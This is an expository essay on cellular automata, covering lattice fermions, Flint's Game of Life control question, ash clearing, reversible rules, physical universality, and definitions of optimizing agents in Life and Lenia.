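The weak nuclear force acts on left-handed electrons but not on right-handed ones, so a lattice that adds a right-handed copy with the same charge to every left-handed particle does not reproduce this force correctly.

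Lattice physicists have several ways around the theorem. Kenneth Wilson added a term that makes the copies too heavy to matter, but it also mixes left-handed and right-handed particles. Another method spreads a particle's components over neighbouring cells, which removes some of the copies but not all. David Kaplan showed in 1992 that particles of one handedness can be confined to one face of a lattice with an extra dimension, with their partners on the opposite face. A fourth method replaces the symmetry between left and right with a slightly altered one that holds exactly on the lattice. These methods work well for the strong force, which acts the same way on left-handed and right-handed particles, but a full lattice version of the weak force is still an open problem.

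Discrete time offers another way to avoid the copies. In an automaton, ω is an angle, so ω and ω + 2π are the same. Under the rule "everything moves one cell to the right", ω equals k. As k runs through its full range, ω increases by 2π and returns to its starting value without ever decreasing, so there is no left-mover. But the automaton above has copies, so discrete time doesn't automatically remove them in three dimensions.

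### Interactions and electromagnetism

Interactions are easiest to handle in one dimension. In 1987, Claudio Destri and Héctor de Vega solved a lattice model of interacting particles that move left and right one step per tick. As the lattice spacing shrinks, it becomes the massive Thirring model, a relativistic theory of interacting particles in one dimension. *A perturbative approach to the solution of the Thirring quantum cellular automaton* (2024) studies the one-dimensional Dirac automaton with an added interaction that gives particles an extra phase when they share a cell.

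Electromagnetism enters the quantum walk through a symmetry. Multiplying every amplitude by the same phase changes nothing observable. If we require this to hold even when each cell has its own phase, an amplitude that moves to the next cell needs a correction for the difference between the two phases. Every link between cells must therefore carry a number, and these numbers represent the electromagnetic field. If we fix them in advance, the quantum walk describes a particle in a given field.

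A full theory also needs a rule for how the field itself changes. In 2023, Nathanaël Eon, Giuseppe Di Molfetta, Giuseppe Magnifico and Pablo Arrighi published an automaton with such a rule for electrons and light in three dimensions. It has the right ingredients and symmetries, but no one has yet shown that it reproduces the measured behaviour of interacting electrons and light at large scales, or that the top speeds of its electrons and light agree without fine-tuning.

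### Wetterich's probabilistic automata

Christof Wetterich, a physicist at Heidelberg, works with classical cells and claims that certain probabilistic automata are quantum field theories of fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons. No two fermions can share a state, so each state is either empty or occupied, and a row of states can be written as a row of bits.

Wetterich's automata start from a random configuration and follow a deterministic, reversible rule. He describes the probabilities by their square roots, which change linearly from tick to tick, as 't Hooft's templates do. In one example, particles of two colours move left or right along a line and can change colour when they meet. He rewrites this rule with the operators that create and remove fermions, and obtains a form of the Thirring model.

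The translation is exact, but any reversible automaton can be put into quantum notation, as 't Hooft's wheels showed. The claim is therefore interesting only if the resulting quantum theories include ones physicists need.

So far the match is narrow. The rule only rearranges configurations, so two particles either change colour or they don't, and the strength of their interaction can't be adjusted freely. In a quantum automaton, by contrast, the phase can be any angle. Mass is also difficult, because a rule that only rearranges bits has no counterpart to a particle that turns round with amplitude 0.6i. Wetterich finds Lorentz symmetry in what he calls the naive continuum limit, which takes the spacing in the equations to zero without calculating how fluctuations change the equations. The difficulty that Collins and his co-authors raised comes from those fluctuations.

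Wetterich argues that quantum correlations need not equal the classical correlations between the automaton's bits. But if detectors and their settings are also patterns of bits, Bell's theorem applies as it does to any other local automaton with a single history. The CHSH value calculated from an experiment's records inside the automaton would then stay between −2 and 2 unless statistical independence failed.

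## Flint's control question in the Game of Life

Wetterich's automata are meant to describe real particles, but the Game of Life is only a toy world. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint used it to ask whether something small can control the future of something vastly larger.

### The question

Flint imagined a board of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. You choose the state of every cell in a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ square in the top-left corner, without seeing the other cells, which are set at random. The control question is whether any choice would make the whole board resemble a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ ticks.

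You choose the starting states of 10⁴⁰ of the 10⁶⁰ cells, or one in every hundred billion billion. Time is less of a problem, because influence can cross the board in 10³⁰ ticks and there is time for 10³⁰ crossings.

Long before the deadline, most of the random part will have settled into ash. Shintyakov (2008) reported in *Ash* that about 2.8% of the cells in a large field of ash are live, almost regardless of how many were live at the start. Whatever comes out of the corner has to survive the gliders that the random part sends out as it settles, clear the ash, and draw a face in its place. Machinery in Life is fragile, and Flint notes that a typical computer built in Life stops working if almost any one of its cells changes.

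### Rival patterns and unreachable boards

The answer to Flint's question, taken literally, is no. Richard Kennaway, a reader, pointed out that the random part of the board might happen to be empty except for a copy of your corner, rotated 180 degrees, in the opposite corner. Life's rule is unchanged by rotation, so the board would keep this symmetry at every later tick. A smiley face lacks this symmetry, so no choice of corner pattern could produce one from this start. Charlie Steiner raised the more general problem that the random part might contain a rival trying to draw a frown.

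Flint therefore asked only for a corner that works for at least 99% of the possible surroundings. Elsewhere in the essay he suggested 1%, which would still be a remarkable degree of control.

Rivals are too rare to affect either figure. A particular pattern that fills a 14×14 square has one chance in 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹, of appearing at a given place. The board has about 10⁶⁰ places, so it should contain about ten copies. For a rival whose design specifies 1,000 cells, the expected number of copies is about 10⁻²⁴¹, and a machine that can build things surely needs more than 1,000.

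On an infinite random board, however, every finite pattern appears somewhere. Dave Greene, a longtime Life engineer, replied to Shintyakov that infinite fields of ash should therefore be stable unless some pattern can reliably copy itself into ash. Such a pattern, if one exists, could eventually dominate the board. Conway and his co-authors had gone further in their book *Winning Ways*, where they thought it probable that intelligent, self-reproducing animals would emerge in a large enough random Life space.

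Flint also had to allow for boards that nothing can produce. A smiley face with every cell specified might be a Garden of Eden, a configuration with no predecessor. Even without this problem, there are only 2^(10⁴⁰) possible corners, and for given surroundings each leads to one final board, so nearly all of the 2^(10⁶⁰) boards are out of reach. Flint therefore asked for a board close to the target, and for a target with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can describe it. This allows a smiley face but rules out a photograph of static.

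### The AI hypothesis

One way to answer yes would be to build an artificial intelligence in the corner. It would collect information with sensors, work out what lies around it, clear the ash and draw the face. Flint's AI hypothesis is the conjecture that any pattern that succeeds will work by perception, cognition and action that we would recognise as AI-like. He doesn't claim that anyone could build such a pattern in Life. Explosions such as supernovas aren't counterexamples, because they affect a huge region but can't arrange it into a chosen shape.

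If the hypothesis is true, we could define AI by its influence instead of its intelligence. Definitions of intelligence usually assume that an agent receives observations and sends actions through fixed channels, and a pattern of cells has no such channels. But we can clearly ask, in any physics, whether a small pattern determines the state of a large region. Flint concluded that whether a world permits AI is a basic fact about its laws, like whether it permits nuclear chain reactions.

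The most pointed reply came from a Life enthusiast who posts as itaibn0, who argued that because ash is statistically the same everywhere, a method that clears one patch will clear the next. Finding the method may take great intelligence, but once found, it can be built into the corner as a fixed routine. The machines would need to track little more than their positions, which determine the part of the face each one draws. If no method of clearing ash exists, no amount of thinking inside the corner will help. On this view the problem is ordinary engineering, like building a rocket that hits a target. itaibn0 made an exception for surroundings that contain intelligent rivals, but such rivals would be vanishingly rare on Flint's board.

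Flint answered that matter in our own universe is also spread fairly evenly, and yet a small device that rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like AI. If Life is different, he wanted to know why. One possible reason is that ash consists mostly of a few kinds of small object that stay where they are, whereas a device spreading through our galaxy would meet weather, geology and perhaps opponents. Another objection was that the designer knows Life's rule and the odds for each cell in advance, so the pattern in the corner has nothing to learn. Hiding the rule from the designer or filling the surroundings with unknown regularities could make the problem require intelligence.

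Flint also weakened his hypothesis in the discussion. Asked about trees and bacteria, which started small and have reshaped the Earth, he replied that they differ from future AI only in degree, and that he had nearly written "life-like" instead of "AI-like". This makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but it leaves little content in the part about cognition, because a bacterium doesn't form hypotheses about its surroundings.

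### What Life engineers have built

The corner would have to hold computers, machines that build things, and probably machines that copy themselves. All of these exist in Life, and they work as long as the space around them is empty.

In *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century*, Wolfram treats the history of Life patterns as a record of how inventions build on each other. Early engineers noticed that colliding gliders can leave other objects behind, and that eight suitably placed gliders make a glider gun. The breeder of 1971 uses streams of gliders to build a row of guns that fire more gliders, so the number of gliders grows as the square of the time. In the 1990s, engineers used parts known since the early 1970s to build a 499×499 pattern that acts as a single Life cell, so copies of it laid side by side can run Life.

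Timing was the hard part of such designs, because early devices for steering gliders worked only if the glider arrived at the right moment in the device's cycle. In 2013, engineers combined part of an older design with a computer search to find the snark, a stable pattern that reflects a glider whenever it arrives.

A universal constructor is the building equivalent of a universal computer. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* defines it as any system with a recipe for every object that colliding gliders can make. Fifteen gliders are supposed to be enough for any such object, however large. They contain very few cells, so the recipe has to be encoded in the distances between them, which can be as long as necessary.

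Machines that copy themselves came later. In 2010 Andrew Wade built Gemini, which moves by constructing a copy of itself and taking the original apart. *New Technology from the Replicator Project* (2013) announced a pattern that leaves the original in place. Each parent could build only one child, because that child blocked it from building another, so the copies formed a line. The announcement described this as unsatisfactory and anticipated a replicator that would fill the plane.

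*1D Conway's Life glider found, 3.7B cells long* (nooks, 2025) describes a spaceship that starts as a single row of cells, develops in two dimensions, and collapses back into the same row after 133,076,755,768 ticks, two cells from where it began. At that speed it would cross Flint's board in about 7 × 10⁴⁰ ticks, and billions of copies would fit along one side of his corner. Flint's numbers therefore leave room for very large, slow machines.

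### Clearing ash

A block in Life gives off nothing, so an agent can find out whether a cell contains part of a block only by sending something there and seeing what comes back. Whatever hits the block also changes it, and may start a reaction that spreads and sends gliders back at the agent. Sceptics of Flint's question therefore doubt that any machine could identify the objects in random ash well enough to remove them.

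In *Life inside the game of life*, itaibn's experiments began when a glider gun happened to survive in the middle of debris and its gliders gradually cut a way out. To test this, itaibn filled a long diagonal strip with random cells, let it settle, and fired gliders into it one at a time from a single spot. With 1,000 or 200 ticks between gliders, the path grew longer on average, and in some runs it reached 10,000 cells. Intervals of 100 and 30 ticks did not seem to work. A path could also shrink by hundreds of cells by chance.

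With gliders 200 ticks apart, lengthening the path by one cell took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 ticks. One machine clearing the whole board at that rate would need 4 × 10⁶³ ticks. Several thousand machines would have to work at once, and the corner has room for them.

A glider's path is also too narrow to build anything in. itaibn tried to widen it by firing 1,000 gliders along one lane, then 1,000 along the next, and so on. This seemed to work at first, but further runs showed that it didn't. Somebody else fired gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would on average destroy more ash than it created, but a "stalagmite" of ash grew instead. Even a narrow path can become blocked for good, because collisions sometimes leave eaters behind. itaibn estimated that a path could reach 2.6 million cells before this happened, but later concluded that the figure was far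 too high.

Greene had thought about the problem for years. In January 2009 he wrote that a reliable ash cleaner "seems very unlikely to exist", and then described what one would have to do. It would sit behind a shield of blocks and test the space in front of it one cell at a time, using a reaction that destroys the most common objects. If the cell was empty, the reaction would send back a glider as an all-clear. If no glider came back, the test had presumably caused an explosion, so the machine would repair its shield and start again from the first cell. If an eater kept absorbing the test without being changed, the machine would switch to a different test. Greene admitted that the reaction this design depended on was purely hypothetical. He later added that some arrangements of ash would send back a false all-clear, and the machine would then start building on top of debris.

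A cleaner that copies itself doesn't have to succeed every time. Greene put the threshold at a failure rate of one half. Suppose each machine tries to build two copies, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the other. Each machine then leaves 2p working copies on average, so the expected number of machines grows if p is above ½. A line of machines may still die out if early attempts fail, with probability ((1 − p)/p)². For p = 0.6 that is 44%, but for a hundred machines started far apart, the chance that every line dies out is about 10⁻³⁵.

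The 2013 replicator couldn't use this margin, because it has only one child. If 99% of its attempts succeeded, it would make 99 copies on average before its line ended. Two children per machine aren't quite enough to make a smiley face either. A failed attempt leaves an explosion that may wreck the neighbours, so the attempts aren't really independent. The machines must also go back and clean up where they failed.

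Flint's question prompted new experiments, and Greene partly changed his mind. Reporting on work up to October 2021, he wrote that the technology "isn't entirely proven yet" but that a workable cleaner looked much more likely than a year earlier. He thought it wouldn't be foolproof but might clear large areas of settled ash so reliably that a very slow constructor could draw the face more than 99% of the time.

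Life engineers were still looking for a way to clear ash in the summer of 2026. *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, a discussion among them, mentions an attempt to find groups of spaceships that clear ash when fired together. The result it reports is a by-product, a block that destroys a certain pair of spaceships and survives, which other engineers quickly used to make a series of new oscillators. The control question was probably still open, since a proven method would have given them less reason to keep looking.

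Greene's design also bears on the AI hypothesis. His cleaner sends out probes, records how far it has got and switches methods when one fails. Flint could call this perception, cognition and action. But Greene chose every response in advance, and the cleaner learns nothing about Life as it runs. A washing machine that checks its water level does much the same. If the cleaner works, it will support the hypothesis only if "AI-like" is read broadly enough to include such machines.

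### Counting in a reversible world

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that Life is irreversible, whereas our physics is reversible as far as anyone knows. Under reversible laws, Flint's task is impossible for typical surroundings.

To see why, suppose a board has eight cells and a reversible rule. You set three cells and chance sets the other five, so there are 32 possible surroundings. You want four particular cells to be dead at the end. Only 16 final boards meet that goal, because the other four cells can be in any of 2⁴ states. A reversible rule never sends two different starting boards to the same final board, so at most 16 of the 32 surroundings can lead to success. You will therefore fail at least half the time, however you set your three cells and however long you wait. If you wanted only three particular cells to be dead, 32 final boards would meet the goal,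 and this argument would no longer rule out succeeding with all 32 surroundings.

In general, suppose the board has N cells, of which you choose m, and you want to fix the final states of k cells. There are 2^(N−m) possible surroundings. If you succeed for a fraction p of them, they lead to p · 2^(N−m) different final boards. Only 2^(N−k) boards have the k cells as you want them, so

p · 2^(N−m) ≤ 2^(N−k), which means k ≤ m + log₂(1/p).

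If p is Flint's 99%, log₂(1/p) is about 0.015, so you can never fix more cells than you chose at the start. If p is his 1%, you can fix at most six more. A corner of 10⁴⁰ cells could draw a perfect face of at most 10⁴⁰ cells somewhere on the board.

Asking only for a resemblance, as Flint did, doesn't help much. If we measure resemblance by the share of cells that match the picture, a random board already matches about half of them. We can count the boards with a given share of mismatches in the same way, and on Flint's board no pattern in the corner could guarantee a match above about 50.000000006%.

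A reversible machine that blanks one region must make another region correspondingly disordered, and a board that is random nearly everywhere has almost no orderly space left to fill. People can tidy a room or make a computer chip because our surroundings are far from random. The Sun is hot and the sky is cold, so we can send the disorder away as heat. Christiano likewise concluded that success requires some assumption about the environment, such as that it is sparse. If nine tenths of the board were known to be empty and only the last tenth were random, a counting argument would not rule out a machine that packs the randomness into a tenth of the board and draws a pattern on the rest, though it wouldn't guarantee that such a machine exists.

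None of this applies to Life, which isn't reversible. Irreversibility removes an obstacle to clearing ash, and some writers take it as a reason to think clearing is possible. But it also makes Life a poor guide to our world on this point, because a machine in Life could clear ash without needing anywhere to put the waste.

Christiano's other concern was that Life lacks conservation of energy, mass and momentum, which we rely on when we build and defend things. A glider gun fires forever without fuel, and a stray glider can make a wall of blocks vanish, whereas a real wall that falls down leaves its bricks behind.

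### Reversible rules and Critters

In late 2022 Alex Altair, who studies optimization, proposed in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* that people who think about agents should switch to reversible rules. He accepted that Life has many advantages, including that any agent in it is made of the same cells as everything else. But things in Life often disappear, and most collisions destroy both objects. He thought reversibility would fix most of these problems.

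One of his examples is a collision between two spaceships. Under a reversible rule, some live cells must eventually leave the area where the ships met. If the debris stayed in a limited area forever, it would eventually repeat a configuration, because only finitely many are possible there. Under a reversible rule, a pattern that repeats must also have been repeating throughout its past, so the debris would always have been in that area and no spaceships could have arrived from outside. In Life, which is not reversible, two gliders can collide and leave nothing.

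Among the rules he recommended are the billiard-ball rule and Critters, which Toffoli and Margolus devised. Critters uses the same shifting 2×2 blocks as the billiard-ball rule:

- A block with two live cells stays as it is.
- A block with no live cells, one or four has every cell flipped, live to dead and dead to live.
- A block with three live cells has every cell flipped and is then turned through 180 degrees.

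Different blocks again have different results, so Critters is reversible too. Empty space flashes, since a block with no live cells becomes fully live and then empty again. Here is a single live cell:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. . . .    # # # #    . . . .    # # # #    . . . .
. # . .    # . # #    . . . .    # # # #    . # . .
. . . .    # # # #    . . # .    # # . #    . . . .
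. . . .    # # # #    . . . .    # # # #    . . . .
```

The cell hops to its diagonal neighbour and back every four ticks. On a finite board, the number of live cells after a tick always equals the number of dead cells before it, so Critters conserves the number of live cells over every two ticks. A structure can therefore break up but can't vanish.

Altair was most interested in what reversibility implies for optimization, which is roughly steering a world into a small set of preferred states. He argued that long-term optimization is impossible in a reversible world with finitely many states, because its history is a cycle that visits each of its states equally often. A reader replied that whoever chooses the starting state also chooses the cycle, and might choose one made up mostly of preferred states. A cycle on Flint's board could also last far longer than 10⁶⁰ ticks, since the board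 has 2^(10⁶⁰) configurations. The counting argument still rules out Flint's smiley face within the time limit, because it holds after any number of ticks.

### Physical universality

In 2010 Dominik Janzing defined physical universality, a different kind of control from the one in Flint's question. A cellular automaton is physically universal if, for any finite region and any transformation of its contents, we can set up the cells outside the region so that the automaton eventually carries out the transformation. The same setup must work whatever the region contains. For example, there must be a setup that turns every live cell in a 1000×1000 square dead and every dead cell live.

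Life isn't physically universal. Aaronson considers a square that is empty except for a single live cell deep inside it. The cell dies at the first tick, leaving the square exactly as it would be if it had started empty. No machine outside can reach the cell before it dies, so none can carry out a transformation that requires different results for the two starting states. The same problem arises for any rule that loses information, so a physically universal rule must be reversible.

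Luke Schaeffer, then a first-year doctoral student of Aaronson's, constructed the first automaton known to be physically universal. Its particles move along the diagonals of a square grid, and their number never changes. They interact only when three of them meet in a 2×2 square. Schaeffer proved that any finite collection of particles soon separates into four clouds, one for each diagonal direction, which then move apart forever without changing.

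This behaviour makes the automaton bad at long computations, because any finite machine eventually flies apart. Finitely many particles can't act as a universal computer in the usual sense, though they can carry out any fixed circuit of logic gates. But the same behaviour makes physical universality possible, because whatever the square contains comes out by itself, encoded in the four clouds. Schaeffer arranged other particles outside the square to catch the clouds and decode them into a string of bits. A circuit of particles then applies the desired transformation to the string, and new clouds carry the result back into the square. He checked the whole process by running it in Golly, a program for simulating cellular automata.

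Aaronson cares about physical universality because he thinks computation universality is too easy to achieve. A universe might contain universal computers, which he calls eggheads, that can look for counterexamples to famous conjectures but can't build a shelter or even find out whether they need one. Physical universality requires a robot as well as a computer. Aaronson doesn't know whether our own universe has the property. Although nothing can look inside a black hole, black holes may not rule it out, because most physicists now think that the information in them comes out in scrambled form as they evaporate.

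Schaeffer's machine is far from an agent in a wild environment. Aaronson says it is wildly sensitive to the slightest noise, and he leaves an error-tolerant version as an exercise. The machine works despite this sensitivity because its designer controls every cell outside the square. Janzing lets only the cells inside the square be unknown, whereas Flint's designer knows only the corner and must cope with unknown cells everywhere else. The counting argument applies to Schaeffer's automaton too. To blank a square of a million unknown cells, his machine needs at least a million known cells outside the square to hold the information. It has an unlimited supply, but Flint's corner has one known cell for every 10²⁰ unknown ones.

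Flint's task is easier in one respect, because drawing a face over random ash requires only erasing what was there, not finding out what it was. Janzing's transformations include some that preserve every detail of the original, so the machine has to be able to read it. No rule allows both kinds of control, because a physically universal rule is reversible, and under a reversible rule no small corner can draw its picture across a random board. If some corner in Life succeeds, it will be because Life's rule erases information about what was there before.

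## Defining an optimizing agent inside a lattice

In Flint's control question, the edge of the corner separates the designer's pattern from the rest of the board. Most lattice worlds have no such boundary. Reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, defines the agent and its environment separately from the start, so researchers can move the agent to another environment and see what it does there. A Life board has only live and dead cells and one rule for all of them. To determine what a glider would do elsewhere, someone must first specify which cells belong to it and how to place them on another board.

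### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint had avoided drawing this line in an earlier essay, *The ground of optimization*, by considering the agent and its surroundings together as one physical system. He called a system an optimizing system if it moves from a broad set of states, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and still does so when disturbed on the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2). A guess of 1 becomes 1.004, and further steps take it to 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and later steps bring it back to 1.414. The basin excludes some starting numbers, although Flint says that any will do. A guess of −1 ends at −1.414, and a guess of 30 overshoots by more at every step and never settles.

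A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, though only weakly. A satellite doesn't, because it never returns to its old orbit after a push. A bottle cap doesn't either, since it keeps water in but can't bring back water that has escaped. A tree does qualify, because it grows to full size even if someone cuts off a branch.

Flint compares optimizing systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. A tree has no such clear division. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would send the system to a different target. Adding a robot that pushes the ball downhill makes the ball-and-valley system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also makes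 the system retargetable, because changing one sign in its program could send the ball to the top of the hill.

Flint's definition is so broad that a random Life board as a whole meets it, although nothing on the board looks like an agent. The board settles into ash, and it usually returns to ash if someone scatters a few more live cells on it. Only about 2^1,840 of the 2^10,000 configurations of a 100×100 board have the 2.8% of live cells typical of ash. *Defining optimization* lists such simple attractors as a difficult case, since people usually reserve the word "optimization" for something surprising or impressive.

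### Patterns, contexts and masks

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) gives exact definitions of robustness and retargetability for Life. Krakovna and Kumar, who work on AI safety, were concerned that agents might emerge inside systems where nobody had designed the interface between agent and world.

They define a pattern as a state of the whole infinite grid. The agent is a pattern p with finitely many live cells. The environment is also a pattern, which they call the context c, so both are the same kind of object. A mask m marks the cells that the agent will occupy. Instantiation then combines the two into one board:

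c_m(p)(i, j) = p(i, j) if m(i, j) is true, and c(i, j) otherwise.

By default, the mask covers the agent's live cells and every cell that touches one. For a glider, that makes 22 cells, 5 live and 17 dead. The mask applies only when the board is assembled. After that, Life's rule updates the board, the glider leaves the masked cells, and the definitions provide no way to track it.

A property P is a set of patterns, such as all boards that show a smiley face. A board achieves P if the board itself or any of its successors is in P. Write c(p) for the agent placed in context c with the usual mask, and let C be a set of contexts. Then:

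- p is robust for P within C if c(p) achieves P for every c in C.
- The basin of attraction of p for P is the largest C for which this holds.
- The minimal property of p within C is the smallest P for which this holds.

Every disturbance has to be in the context from the beginning, for example as a glider that will hit the agent after 1,000 ticks. Krakovna and Kumar think this leaves out some disturbances. An experimenter who changes cells during the run could create a Garden of Eden, a configuration that no starting board leads to.

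### An eater as a robust pattern

The eater is their main example of an optimizing system in Life. It has seven live cells. Here a glider comes down from the upper left:

```
tick 0             tick 1             tick 2             tick 3
. . # . . . . .    . # . . . . . .    . . # . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
# . # . . . . .    . . # # . . . .    . . . # . . . .    . . # . . . . .
. # # . . . . .    . # # # . . . .    . # . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
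. . . . # # . .    . . . # # # . .    . . . . . # . .    . . . . # # . .
. . . . # . # .    . . . . # . # .    . . . # # . # .    . . . . # . # .
. . . . . . # .    . . . . . . # .    . . . . . . # .    . . . . . . # .
. . . . . . # #    . . . . . . # #    . . . . . . # #    . . . . . . # #
```

At tick 2 the eater has lost its top-left cell and gained one below and to the left. At tick 3 it has its original shape again, and the last cell left from the glider dies at tick 4. Let P contain only the board with this eater alone on it, and let C contain every context with a single glider approaching along this diagonal, at any distance. The eater is robust for P within C.

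Whether the eater is robust for P depends on C. If the glider arrives one column further to the right, it destroys both the eater and itself, leaving the board empty. If C includes that context, the eater is no longer robust for P, only for a larger property, such as the one that contains both the lone eater and the empty board. Krakovna and Kumar's claim that the eater is robust to gliders travelling in its direction is therefore too broad.

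The word "achieves" also makes the minimal property ambiguous. Every glider that starts far up the diagonal passes through the position shown at tick 0, so the board at tick 0 is as small a target as the lone eater. Krakovna and Kumar mention a stricter condition, which they call fixing a property, where the board must eventually enter P and stay there. Of these two targets, only the lone eater meets that condition.

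Most Life patterns are much less robust than the eater. A block regrows any single deleted cell, but one extra live cell touching its side destroys it in four ticks. Readers of the essay listed some better designs, including an eater that can absorb gliders on four adjacent diagonals. One reader suggested a wall that collapses the same way wherever a glider hits it, with machinery behind it to rebuild it. Nobody in the discussion knew of a pattern that recovers from a change to any one of its cells.

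### The empty board and the missing measure of size

Krakovna and Kumar originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system because one or two live cells added to it die, leaving it empty again. They then realized that every finite pattern has this kind of robustness and would therefore also count as an optimizing system. For example, a lone live cell placed far from a block dies before it can affect the block.

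They dropped the example and added a note that the criterion is not very interesting, but did not change the definition of robustness, so the problem remains. A reader proposed treating the block and the distant cell as two separate systems, since neither can affect the other in time. This would remove the simplest cases, but it needs a rule for dividing a board into systems.

Krakovna and Kumar say that a pattern looks more like an optimizer the larger C is and the smaller P is, but they don't define "larger" or "smaller". Counting contexts gives the wrong ranking, because most of the eater's robustness would then be the kind that every pattern has. A lone live cell can sit in any of a million places in a distant 1000×1000 square without affecting the final board. This is true of the empty board as well as the eater. The eater's special ability to absorb gliders covers only 4,000 contexts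 if we count gliders up to 1,000 diagonal steps away, with four phases for each step.

Kolmogorov complexity, which Flint's control question also uses, is another candidate, but it doesn't measure how demanding a target is either. The target "any board at all" has a very short description, and every pattern achieves it immediately. One reader suggested using entropy from physics, which for a set of equally likely boards is the logarithm of their number. But this would reproduce the eater's problem unless somebody also specified which contexts to count.

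### Changing the target

The definition of retargetability has the same gap. A pattern p is retargetable for a set G of possible goals if there is a set of contexts C such that, for every goal Pᵢ in G, some small change to p gives a pattern pᵢ that is robust for Pᵢ within C.

One example is a glider gun at the centre of the board, with four goals of the form "there is a glider in the upper right quarter", one for each quarter. Turning the gun by 90 degrees changes which goal it achieves. The turn alters many cells, but it is small in the sense that it takes few words to describe. Another example is a Turing machine built in Life that computes some function f. For each input x, the goal is a board on which the output tape holds f(x), and writing a different x on the input tape is a small change by any of the measures above.

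Both examples require restricted contexts. Krakovna and Kumar allow only stable patterns that don't overlap the machine or, in the gun's case, its line of fire. Nothing in these contexts touches the machines, so they are retargetable but not robust to any real disturbance.

Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change gives a pattern a new goal, something in the context might make that change by accident. A Turing machine, for example, isn't robust to contexts that alter its input.

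We can test this on a machine that draws a smiley face if a certain block is present and a frown if it isn't. A single well-aimed glider can remove a block, so one glider can change the machine's goal. Now suppose the machine has three such blocks and draws the smiley face if most of them are present. If stray gliders remove each block with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least two is about 0.03%. With 101 blocks, the chance of losing most of them is about 10⁻⁷³. The machine's designer can still change the goal by removing all the blocks, a change that takes only a few words to describe.

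Whether robustness and ease of retargeting conflict therefore depends on how we measure change. If we count cells, they strictly trade off, because a machine that is harder to change by accident also takes more cells to change on purpose. If we measure the length of the change's description, the machine can be easy to retarget and very robust to random damage, though not to an opponent who knows where the blocks are. The example also assumes that the rest of the machine survives the stray gliders, which would be the hard part in Life.

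### Beer's glider

In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer (2014) took a different approach to robustness, asking what a pattern can go through and still exist. His framework comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell's chemical reactions make the components that keep those reactions going. Beer proposed that a glider does something similar, because its cells switch each other on and off in a way that keeps producing a glider.

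Beer counted the dead cells next to a glider's live ones as part of the glider, since the glider depends on their being dead. This gives the same 22 cells as Krakovna and Kumar's mask. Of the 512 possible 3×3 patterns, 16 are gliders, all rotations or reflections of two shapes. Another 24 cells surround the 22, so each shape has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible immediate surroundings. He tried them all on both shapes, with the rest of the grid empty.

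For one glider shape, 99.57% of the surroundings were lethal, meaning that there was no glider on the next tick, and for the other, 99.87% were. A glider therefore survives in roughly 72,000 surroundings for the first shape and 22,000 for the second. For example, when the glider has one cell at the top and three in the bottom row, a lone live cell two rows above the top cell dies without any effect. A lone live cell two rows below the middle of the bottom row results in six live cells and no glider on the next tick.

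The surroundings that a glider survives fall into six classes. Two have no effect on it, and the others turn it in a new direction or move it to a different point in its cycle. Maturana and Varela use the term "cognitive domain" for the set of all interactions that a system survives, because they think a system can "know" something only by changing in response to it without falling apart. Beer concedes that this use of "cognitive" is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral.

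The percentages make gliders look more fragile than they usually are. They are averages over all possible surroundings, weighted equally, so on average half the surrounding cells are live. If 2.8% of the cells were live, as in ash, and each was independent of the others, all 24 surrounding cells would be dead about half the time.

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul derived the limits of a glider's survival from its own workings, without testing every surrounding. They traced every process in a glider by which the rule turns a cell on or off or leaves it unchanged. This gave a network of 352 processes with 5,912 links, where a link means that one process produces something another needs. From this network they recovered the 16 gliders and the same map of reactions that the exhaustive search had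 found.

Beer and colleagues then added the next ring of cells, for 78 in total. About 1.4 × 10¹⁷ configurations of these cells have a glider in the middle, and the glider survives the next tick in about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ of them, or one in 790. Beer and colleagues contrast this with models in which the modeller decides when something is dead, for example when a chemical falls below a chosen level. The glider's limits follow from Life's rule once somebody has chosen to trace the glider, but the network doesn't explain why an observer should choose it.

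A glider also changes its surroundings, which can in turn affect the glider. Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, worked out every such exchange on sufficiently small Life boards, and so found every history a glider can have on them.

### Creatures in Lenia

Lenia is a continuous relative of Life. A cell's state can be any number between 0 and 1, and it rises or falls slightly at each tick depending on a weighted average of the cells around it. Researchers found many moving, lifelike patterns in it by hand, but these often died when they hit something. Readers of *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* proposed Lenia as a test world for agents, partly because it seems to support sturdier patterns than Life.

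Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, searched for such patterns automatically. They gave each cell a second value that marks obstacles, which the creature's matter cannot enter. A creature has no sensors, so an obstacle can affect it only by deforming it.

The search adjusted both the rule and the starting pattern, so it was designing a world together with its inhabitant. It went through these steps:

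1. Pick a target position a little further away than the patterns found so far have reached.
2. Start from a rule and starting pattern that came close to it.
3. Run the world for 50 ticks and compare the result with a disc at the target position.
4. Adjust the rule and the starting pattern by gradient descent, which means changing every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
5. Test the result, store it and pick a new target.

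The left half of the grid was empty, and the right half had obstacles in new random places each time. Training on the early targets produced patterns that held together and moved. The patterns could reach later targets only by getting past obstacles.

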